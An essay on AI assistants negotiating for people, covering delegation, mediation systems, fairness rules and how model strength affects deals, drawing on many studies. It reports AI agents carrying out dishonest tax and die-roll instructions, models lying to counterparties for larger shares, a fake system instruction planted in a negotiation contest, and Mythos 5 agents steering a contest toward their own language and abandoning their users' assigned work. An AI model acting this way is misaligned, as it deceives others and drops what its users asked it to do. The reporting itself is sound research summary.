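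In a large agreement, mistakes of this kind would partly cancel out. Suppose the assistants of 10,000 households typically misjudge the value of a road repair by $100, some guessing too high and others too low. The average will be off by only about a dollar, so the group can tell quite reliably whether the repair is worth its cost. Some households will still pay $150 for a repair worth $100 to them. The mistakes also cancel only if they are independent. If all the assistants run on one model, and that model overestimates the repair's value to each household by $40, the average will be $40 too high however many households take part.

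### Getting a machine to cheat

An assistant given a vague goal can act in ways its user would not have ordered outright. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report the result of a die roll, with more money for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. Among people who had a machine report for them, about three-quarters were honest when they wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. When they instead chose a setting between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out the rest, 12% to 16% were honest.

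In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. The same gap appeared in a task in which participants reported income for tax. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually didn't eliminate it.

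The models in these experiments are old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the die-roll result is mainly about people, and better models won't change it unless they also refuse vague requests. The taxpayer in *April 15, 2040* would not have had to ask for fraud in earlier years. Saying "Get my bill down" would have been enough, and the taxpayer could still have felt honest. An interview meant to represent someone properly therefore has to cover which methods they are willing to endorse as well as what they hope to gain.

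### People who overrule good proposals

If assistants misjudge their users, users could check each decision. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested what users lose by doing so. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade.

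Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could use, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself.

Players could also play any turn without the AI. All three kinds of help ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra instructions that made it better than people at this game.

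More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only the delegate significantly raised the total surplus of the groups that had access to it. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". In all three games, proposals written by the AI created more joint surplus than those written by people, but players with an adviser or a coach often altered or ignored the AI's proposals and drifted back towards the trades that people make unaided. The researchers think players were adjusting the offers to fit cautious social norms. For instance, a player might change an offer of seven red for three green into an even swap, which looks fairer but may gain both sides less.

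Players who went without help benefited from other players' delegates. Their surplus rose by 21.6% because they had better offers to accept. The evidence that delegating benefited the individual who did it is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive. If so much of the benefit goes to other people, individuals will use delegates less than would be best for the group. The free-rider problem could then arise earlier than usual, when people decide whether to let an assistant negotiate at all.

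The chip game measures the harm human interference does when the assistant knows exactly what its user wants, because the game assigned every chip a value for every player. When the assistant knows less, people still need to step in, because that is how its mistakes come to light. In the book market, a five-minute chat left an agent wrong about 39% of pairs, and a user who overruled it would often have been right. Ideally, an assistant would let its user correct its idea of what they want, but discourage them from spoiling a good offer merely because it looks odd.

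### How people treat someone else's assistant

How well an AI assistant represents someone also depends on the people it bargains with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants divided 12 points in groups of three. A split took effect once at least two players agreed on it and held to it for ten seconds, so a pair could leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI but didn't know their own label. People made every decision, whatever the label, so any difference in earnings had to come from the labels.

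In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. They were part of slightly fewer agreements (83.5% against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap appeared even when all three players had accepted the deal, and it began with the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. This changed little over ten rounds with the same partners.

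The researchers had expected people to be kinder to an AI acting for a human, and told half of the groups that their AI was doing so. This made almost no difference to the gap, which was £0.148 a round for AI delegates and £0.160 for AI agents acting on their own.

An experiment at the University of Osaka found that a human beneficiary has some effect, but only on one side of the bargain. In Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), pairs divided 100 points over at most three stages. The opener made the first and third offers, and the other player made the second. Points lost value at each stage. By the second, a point was worth 60% of its original value to the opener and 40% to the other player, and by the third, 36% and 16%. If both players had cared only about points, the opener would have offered 16 and kept 84, because the other player could get no more than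 16 by waiting.

Some participants faced another person, and some faced an agent based on OpenAI's GPT models. In a third version, the agent's earnings could affect another participant's pay. People offered more to humans than to the AI, and telling them that a human might benefit didn't make their offers significantly more generous. But it did make them more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI, and the two sides reached deals sooner. Fu and colleagues suggest that the temptation to use the advantage of moving first outweighed concern for the beneficiary, whereas someone deciding whether to reject an offer can easily see that refusing may cost a real person money.

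In both experiments, people made lower opening offers to an AI, even when they knew it was acting for someone. Other results point the other way. In scenario experiments by Shen and Jin, cited by Fu and colleagues, consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when haggling with an algorithm, because they assumed its offer was better informed.

In a large agreement, the mix of people and AI agents matters a great deal. Godazgar and colleagues found that the gap was nearly twice as wide in groups with two human labels as in groups with two AI labels. In groups where everyone had the AI label, players averaged £0.77, close to the £0.81 in all-human groups. The penalty may therefore fall mostly on early users, whose assistants negotiate with people who still speak for themselves. These users would have a reason to hide that a machine is bargaining for them, and an assistant would have to choose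 between serving its user and being open with the other side.

### What an assistant owes each side

Lawyers and brokers have long faced versions of this choice. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Colliander writes that the company has in mind everything from haggling over a purchase to customer service disputes and pay negotiations. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and that it declined to comment. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the work, and the norms are not public.

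An assistant's main duties to its user are loyalty and competence. Anthropic's researchers note that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and that brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar requirements, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test could be modelled on the ranking exercise from the book market. Before an assistant signs a collective agreement, its user could rank ten possible versions of the terms, and the assistant would try to predict the ranking. If it scored 61%, most people would probably want to talk with it again before it signed.

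Loyalty is harder to guarantee when one company supplies the assistants on both sides. A lawyer ordinarily can't represent both the buyer and the seller in a sale, but when two assistants are built on the same model, that model represents both sides, as it did for every pair of agents in Project Swap. This need not hurt either user if the developer keeps their information separate and has no stake in the outcome, but the developer may well have a stake in a deal among millions of people.

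At a minimum, an assistant shouldn't lie to the other side about the facts. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but they don't ordinarily count remarks about what price a client would accept as statements of material fact. By that standard, Ana's assistant couldn't say that the brakes are new if they aren't, but it could say that she won't take less than $180 even if she would.

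This freedom to misstate limits does the most damage in large groups, where a worthwhile project can fail because people disguise how much they value it. So there is a case for holding AI assistants in collective negotiations to a stricter standard than lawyers, under which they may keep a user's limit secret but may not misstate it. An assistant that followed this rule while others bluffed would serve its user badly, so the rule would have to apply to every assistant in the negotiation.

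Considerate behaviour by an agent seems to put its user at little disadvantage. Being ruthless helped an agent very little in the book market, and in the large negotiation competition at MIT, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. But an assistant also has to protect itself against tricks like the fake system instruction in that competition. According to Colliander, Anthropic is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". An agent that believes everything it is told will give away Ana's limit, but it shouldn't be so suspicious that it dismisses Ben when he truthfully says that his train leaves in an hour.

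### How often must the assistant ask?

Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document might not legally bind the user to whatever the agent agrees to. Anthropic said in April that the legal frameworks for AI agents that make deals on people's behalf didn't yet exist. The document is also limited as evidence of consent, because a user can't approve in advance a clause that they didn't foresee and that another assistant invents later.

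The assistant could come back with a question whenever something new comes up, but each question takes time and attention, and people who face dozens of them start to approve everything unread. A sensible rule is to ask when

p × L > k,

where p is the chance that the user would have decided differently, L is what the user loses if the assistant goes ahead wrongly, and k is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ana would refuse payment in instalments, and that wrongly accepting it would cost her $20. The expected loss is $2, which may not justify a phone call during dinner. A 5% chance of a $5,000 mistake in a salary negotiation comes to $250, and the assistant should call.

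The weak point is p, because an overconfident assistant will ask the person too few questions, and the person will take its silence as a sign of competence. The assistant therefore needs a record of how often its past guesses were right, like the one the book rankings provided.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose how confident they are. They also propose that assistants act on their own but leave the user a veto window, so that an offer goes through unless the user cancels it within a set period. Treating silence as approval seems harmless for a used book. It is much harder to defend for an agreement that will bind someone for decades, because the silent people will include those who were ill, busy or confused by the message.

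Large agreements make frequent consultation impractical. If 10,000 people must approve each change of wording and 99% of them reply within a day, a hundred replies are still missing at the end of that day. The assistants in Nisan's story ask their users only at the end. Asking some questions early would be better, while the answers can still change the draft. An assistant could ask about the two or three trade-offs where it is least sure what its user wants, and check again if the draft crosses a limit the user has set.

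The taxpayer needs a separate safeguard before signing, because everything they hear about the deal comes from the assistant that negotiated it. A second assistant, built by another developer and not involved in the talks, could read the same terms and make the best case for refusing.

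## How could thousands of assistants find a deal, and which deal is fair?

An assistant that knows its user well still has to find terms that thousands of other people can accept. Nisan's tax story doesn't explain how the assistants did this. Each knew only its own user's wishes, but they would have had to search through countless possible agreements, most of which would suit hardly anyone.

### Haggling in pairs

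The assistants could talk two at a time, as Ana's and Ben's do over the bicycle. Among n assistants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten assistants, 499,500 for a thousand and about 50 million for ten thousand. Software could probably manage 50 million short conversations, but the conversations affect one another. Suppose the ten households on the private road negotiate their shares of the repair bill in pairs. If one household persuades its neighbour to pay $20 more, any agreements the neighbour has made with the other eight are based on an outdated figure. They may have to negotiate again, and each new negotiation can upset other agreements.

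Trading goods is easier, because two parties can swap without changing anyone else's terms. Even so, small groups miss much of the surplus. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people in groups of three play much the same chip-trading game as in *Choose Your Agent*. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this one game. Each Bayesian agent starts with every possible set of values for the other players and rules out those that are inconsistent with an acceptance or a refusal.

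Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the largest total surplus that the players could reach without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 54–69%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42–45%. All of them captured less when the game had more colours of chip.

Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but still earned the most. People tended to swap equal numbers. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Other models readily accepted these offers, and then lacked the chips for a better trade later.

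Both language models date from May 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The Bayesian agents' shortfall is more informative because they knew how the game assigned values and calculated every offer, yet three of them still missed at least a fifth of the surplus. Nine turns may have been too few to find the rest, but a group of thousands would have far more to find.

### One mediator and one draft

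A mediator that talks to every assistant needs only one channel per assistant. For 10,000 assistants, that means 10,000 channels instead of the about 50 million needed for every pair to talk directly. The mediator collects what the parties want, writes a draft, asks for objections and revises until enough parties accept. Everyone responds to the same draft, so one change doesn't set off a chain of reopened side deals.

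Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes a possible process in which each AI assistant reads its user's documents and asks about the points where it is least sure. The assistant then negotiates through a neutral mediator, which can hear secrets from each side without passing them on. It returns with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult. For groups of 3 to 300 people, Forethought also imagines a quicker version in which the mediator interviews people directly.

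Forethought admits that the parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, unless the mediator gives up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which chances to do so are rare, offer little gain or are hard to recognise. The last protection is likely to weaken as assistants get better at strategy. The sketch also depends on better security for high-stakes talks than exists today, and on assistants that serve users' real interests instead of just pleasing them. Forethought suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature.

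The best-known working mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It looks for a statement that a small group can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate statements for the group.
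3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. It compares candidates two at a time and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and ranks new candidates that take the criticisms into account.

More than 5,000 people took part, and they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to this success. A small, older model trained on real rankings predicted people's rankings better than a large general-purpose one. Groups were less divided after taking part. The statements at first reflected majority and minority views in proportion, but gave the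 minority extra weight after the round of criticism.

Some critics reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument of one, Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. For bargaining, a bigger limitation is that people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. A household can fully agree that everyone should pay a fair share of the road's cost and still refuse a bill for $200.

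The Habermas Machine's groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues worry that, with a much larger group, the system might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. Their proposal, which nobody has tested, is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. That takes 111 small mediations, and participants could inspect the statement from each one.

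Much would depend on the seating. If every stage followed its majority, 216 people could outvote the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in six of the clusters. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but people would have to trust whoever runs the draw.

### When assistants do the deliberating

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents deliberate while their users were away. On its public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can join discussions on its own. In each discussion, it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposals. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick the current winner. When someone adds a proposal, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to move it. No two participants have to be present at the same time, which would be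 a great help in an agreement among thousands.

The site had gathered 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 discussions, or about 17 per discussion. The opinions were more alike when agents worked from their notes than when they had just interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that these opinions reflected the models' own views instead of the users'. Users could edit anything their agents wrote for them, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion.

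The researchers also compared ten ways of producing the final statement, with two language models as judges. The website's method was the best at finding statements that matched the agents' views. But the judges rated it 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how ready its statements were to put into practice, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't easily be both widely acceptable and specific.

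It is unclear how sharply these aims conflict, because the two judges disagreed. One judge rated the specific statement closer to the agents' views than a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%. A collective agreement needs a specific statement, because nobody can comply with a tax deal, for example, if it leaves out the rates.

### A statement for every large group

A system could also write several statements, so that every large group gets one it likes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a procedure that guarantees this under certain assumptions. Suppose 100 people are to get five statements, one for every 20 people:

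1. A language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would rate most highly, judging each group by its least satisfied member.
2. That statement goes on the list, and the 20 people who like it best leave the pool.
3. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until the list has five statements.

With n people and k statements, each group has n/k members. The procedure guarantees that no group of at least n/k people is ignored. For example, if everyone in such a group would rate the same statement 5 or higher, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate 5 or higher.

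This is because the whole group is available until its first member leaves the pool, so the model could have chosen the group's own statement at that point. If it chose a different one, everyone who left with that statement, including that first member, must have given it at least a 5.

The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. In a trial on abortion policy, GPT-4o correctly predicted which of two statements a person had rated higher 87% of the time, using that person's long written answers and their ratings of four other statements. The agents in Anthropic's book market were right 61% of the time after a five-minute chat. Better information may help a great deal, but people's views on abortion may also be easier to predict than their taste in books.

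Fish and colleagues used answers from 100 Americans to write five statements, then assigned one statement to each person in a new sample of 100. Of the people in the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

The model can read about only so many people at once, which makes very large groups difficult. Fish and colleagues proved that, with n people and k statements, no procedure can keep the guarantee in every case if the model reads about fewer than (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people at a time. For 10,000 people and five statements, that minimum is 1,600. But the proof relies on contrived cases in which opinions follow no pattern. If opinions have some structure, a random sample is enough, and its size depends on the number of statements and the complexity of the opinions, not on the size of the population. The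 theoretical case that this method could work for a million people is therefore stronger than the case for haggling or a single mediator.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops the assumption of a perfect model. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also limits the total length of the list and divides the space in proportion to how many people hold each view, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the words.

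These methods produce a list of statements, which may contradict each other, rather than a single deal. A list is fine if five neighbourhoods can each sign their own road agreement, but it doesn't work for a fishing fleet, which can't follow five different limits on its total catch. A mediator for the fleet could still use the list for first drafts and to see which groups a single text would have to satisfy.

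### How agents behave in groups

None of these experiments comes close to an agreement among thousands. The chip game had three players and the Habermas Machine at most five. The abortion trial involved 100 people at each stage, but they didn't bargain with each other. Experiments in which agents share a resource or a task are also small, and their results are mixed.

*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, describes a fishery that six identical AI agents shared for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. In one version, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also sent messages about how their behaviour would change if conditions changed, and software combined these messages before each agent's next decision. The fish population fell from about 2,500 to under 200 in both versions. It stayed near 29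 with ordinary messages but recovered to 701 with the added software. The agents earned $44,100 in total with the software, compared with $25,324 without it.

Chopra's own team designed the software, called the Ripple Effect Protocol, so other researchers should repeat the test. The protocol also failed to prevent the first collapse, and some real fish stocks might not recover from one. Still, messages like these could help a mediator, because an assistant that says "we would fish less if the others did" reveals more about possible deals than one that only announces this week's catch.

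Agents that run on the same model can cause trouble by behaving alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A mediator could face a similar flood if ten thousand assistants all sent their objections the moment a draft appeared. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could first agree on rules for such situations.

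Groups also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups running on other models did in 17–36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Human groups have the same weakness. People don't mention what only they know, or they drop it once the others seem to agree.

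In talks over a fishery, one skipper's assistant might be the only one that knows the fish have moved their spawning ground. In an open discussion among thousands of assistants, the others could easily miss that fact. A mediator that questions each assistant privately is more likely to learn it, and the single agent's near-perfect score suggests that the mediator could then use the facts well.

### Four ways to split the water

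A search can turn up many deals that everyone would prefer to no deal, so the group needs a rule for choosing one. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulated groups of agents and found that discussion seldom changed the agents' preferences. But the same preferences led to different results depending on whether the group used majority choice, the median or unanimity.

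Suppose two farms can dig a shared well that yields 100 barrels of water a day. The first farm can use at most 40 barrels, and the second could use all 100. Without a deal nobody digs, and both get zero.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. If the first farm gets x barrels, the product is x(100 − x), which grows until x reaches 50. The first farm can use at most 40 barrels, so it gets 40 and the second gets 60.

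Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Here the maximums are 40 and 100, so

x/40 = (100 − x)/100,

which gives x ≈ 29. The first farm gets about 29 barrels and the second about 71, and each has 71% of its maximum.

Both answers are defensible. Nash's rule gives the first farm all the water it can use but the second only 60% of what it could use, which the second may well consider unfair. But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a farm can raise its share by increasing the amount it could use, even if it never receives that much. If the first farm could use 60 barrels, it would receive 37.5, and if it could use 100, it would receive 50. Nash's rule would give it 50 in both cases, because it could use its full half either way.

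Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list two more rules. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and the utilitarian rule maximises the total. Their answers can change if a barrel is worth more to one farm than to the other:

| Rule | Split if a barrel is worth the same to both | Split if a barrel is worth $3 to the first farm and $1 to the second |
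|---|---|---|
| Nash | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 29 / 71 | 29 / 71 |
| Egalitarian | 40 / 60 | 25 / 75 |
| Utilitarian | Any split that wastes no water | 40 / 60 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require a way to compare one party's gain with another's. This is fairly easy for barrels with a market price, but hard for something like peace and quiet.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies Nash's rule to any number of people by multiplying all their gains together. Under this rule, raising one person's gain from $1 to $2 counts as much as raising another's from $1,000 to $2,000, and a single person who gains nothing brings the product to zero. Using it for thousands of people would mean estimating thousands of gains. Levine and colleagues therefore want AI systems to use substitutes that take less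 effort, such as a simulated negotiation or a rule from an earlier agreement, when greater accuracy isn't worth the extra effort. They think real bargaining matters most in new situations with many parties, which would include the first large agreements between assistants.

### When assistants disagree about fairness

Developers could build assistants that follow different but reasonable fairness rules. Stastny and colleagues tested this situation with pairs of small learning agents. In one game, the two agents had to coordinate on one of two options, and each option favoured a different agent. They were like a couple who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

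The agents learned to cooperate with a training partner and then played with agents that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, they usually did well with these strangers too. In the unequal games, they did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same fairness rule, and much worse with those that followed a different one. Sometimes an agent punished its partner for trying to even out the rewards, because it mistook this for cheating.

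The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable rules and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following another one. Cooperation now failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts two rules ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. These agents were simple and knew each other's rewards. Assistants based on language models could discuss their disagreement, but they would also have to find out what each side wants.

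AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a way to compromise without rewarding stubbornness. Suppose Ana and Ben would get 8 points each without a deal. Ana's assistant thinks 12 points each is fair, while Ben's thinks 11 for Ana and 13 for Ben is fair. If Ana's assistant accepts the split Ben's assistant prefers, Ben gains from his assistant's idea of fairness, and others will have a reason to adopt it. If neither assistant accepts the other's split, Ana and Ben get only 8 each.

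Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Ana's assistant could accept 10 for Ana and 11 for Ben. Both do better than with no deal, but Ben gets less than the 12 he would get under Ana's terms, so he gains nothing by inflating his claim. Ben's assistant can accept for the same reason, since Ana gets less than the 11 it considers fair for her.

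A commenter called Stuart suggested a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. That would give Ana 11 and Ben 12. Another commenter objected that Ben's assistant could then lower Ana's share, out of spite or for no reason, without reducing Ben's. Under Yudkowsky's rule, doing this would always leave Ben with less too.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post, extends the idea to any number of parties. Each party marks the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The procedure then picks an outcome that everyone has marked and that can't be improved for anyone without hurting someone else or leaving the marked set. Under certain mathematical conditions such an outcome always exists, but it may be a poor one. In one example, two players could get 1 point each, but because each insists that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8, they end up with about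 0.77 each.

With thousands of parties, the losses could be much larger, because a few assistants with extreme ideas of fairness could make the result worse for everyone. Agreeing on one rule in advance would probably be better, ideally before anyone knows whom it will favour.

But an assistant that can foresee the result will try to influence the choice of rule. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to choose the language that performed best in a contest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, had reasoned that a contest was a principled solution and that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself not to be seen picking measurements to suit its side. The other two accepted the result and abandoned the work their users had given them.

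## Do stronger AI agents get better deals?

The three agents in the programming-language contest ran on the same model, so none had an advantage in general ability. People's assistants will be less evenly matched, because some users will pay for the best model and others will use whatever comes free with their phone. If stronger models get better terms, people with weaker ones have good reason to stay out of any agreement that assistants negotiate.

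A stronger assistant could help its user in three ways. Suppose again that Ana won't sell her bicycle for less than $150 and Ben will pay up to $200:

- It could make the total larger. If Ben's assistant finds out that Ana would otherwise throw away a helmet and lock worth $30 to Ben, including them raises the surplus from $50 to $80.
- It could win a larger share. A price of $160 instead of $190 moves $30 from Ana to Ben and creates nothing.
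- It could avoid plain errors. An assistant that loses track of its instructions might sell the bicycle for $140, which is worse for Ana than no sale.

A larger total can make up for a smaller share. If Ana and Ben would have split $50 evenly, and Ben's better assistant raises the total to $80, Ana still does better if she gets more than $25, or about 31% of the new total. One assistant's error is easy to confuse with the other's skill. With the original $50 surplus, a price of $140 gives Ben a $60 gain, but only because Ana's assistant sold below her limit.

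### Two grades of assistant in one market

The closest thing to a field test is Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office. AI agents traded the employees' belongings on their behalf, each with $100 to spend, in four parallel copies of the market. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods. The mixed markets let the researchers compare how the same person, with the same items and instructions, did with each model.

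Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The price differences show that Opus agents took a larger share of the value, since every dollar one side gains on price comes from the other. The measured differences may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at picking which deals to pursue. It is less clear whether the extra deals created value. Opus agents may have found trades that nobody else would have made, or they may have reached popular items before the Haiku agents did, in which case the market as a whole gained little.

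Participants who had the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weak evidence of fairness, because a mix of deals that cheat buyers and deals that cheat sellers would also average out to about 4. Participants also ranked their sets of deals from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus deals and 11 preferred their Haiku deals. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether people can detect a subtle difference, but if they can't, they won't know to replace an agent that is losing them money.

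### How strong agents win a larger share

Project Deal compared two models from one company. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from three companies in 15,000 simulated sales. Each model played buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon. The buyer's limit was high enough for a deal in 400 of these listings and too low in the other 200. The seller named a price first, and talks could last up to ten rounds.

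OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. The lowest shares were 24% for a buyer (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 50% for a seller (DeepSeek-V3). Despite bargaining hard, o3 also closed the most deals, completing 98% of possible deals as a buyer and 96% as a seller.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them, giving up more than half of its remaining margin each round. With a cost of $100 and a buyer willing to pay $200, it would typically open at about $304 and settle near $177. Starting high and coming down in steps let it find out roughly how much each buyer would pay, instead of asking everyone for the same price. As a buyer, o3 raised its offers more slowly than the other models.

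As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, conceded quickly, ended talks soonest and failed to close 14% of possible deals. Multiplying each model's share by its deal rate gives a rough measure of how much of the available surplus it captured, which is 46% for o3 as a buyer and 21% for Flash. If Flash had closed deals as often as o3 but on its usual terms, it would have captured only 24%. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap therefore comes from how the surplus was divided, and the rest from deals Flash failed to close.

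Friendly agents did best in the MIT competition, which at first seems to contradict this. The 278 entrants wrote instructions for agents and didn't build models, so the competition tested strategies. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly an agent pushes its own side's interests. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. In completed deals, however, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones.

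An agent can also be warm without conceding quickly. One successful entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all else and use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can". Another, The Art of the Deal, was told to win by ruthless tactics. According to MIT Sloan, other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much value. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Every negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, which probably favours tricks that a repeat customer would remember.

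Instructions had less effect in Anthropic's markets. In both Project Deal and the later book market, the choice of model mattered more. Project Deal sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for these higher asking prices, aggressive instructions made no significant difference.

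In some settings, though, how patient an agent is told to be can matter more than anything else. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied agents that bargain over supply contracts, where delay costs money. Which company built a model predicted who would gain at whose expense better than the model's capability rank did. But the instruction about patience had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gains. The best level of patience depended on the agent's role and model. A user with a mediocre model could therefore do quite well by choosing that level carefully, but few people would know which one to choose.

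Some agents also gain by lying. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on negotiation exercises from a business-school course. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lied in 50% of price-only cases and 23% of cases with several issues. Price negotiation relies heavily on claims that are hard to check, such as a rival offer or an urgent deadline.

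### Do stronger agents find more to share?

When price is the only issue, agents maximize their total surplus by closing every worthwhile deal. With several issues, they can also increase it through trades that suit both sides, such as a later starting date in exchange for a higher salary. *PieArena* measured this ability by having two copies of one model negotiate a job offer. Since neither side is stronger, the relevant measure is the share of the largest possible surplus that they find together.

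The researchers then gave the models a scaffold, which is extra software around a model that structures its work. One part kept track of what the other side seemed to want, and another set a goal and tactics for each round. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students did the same exercise without AI. The average results, as a share of the largest possible surplus, were:

| Negotiators | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
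|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
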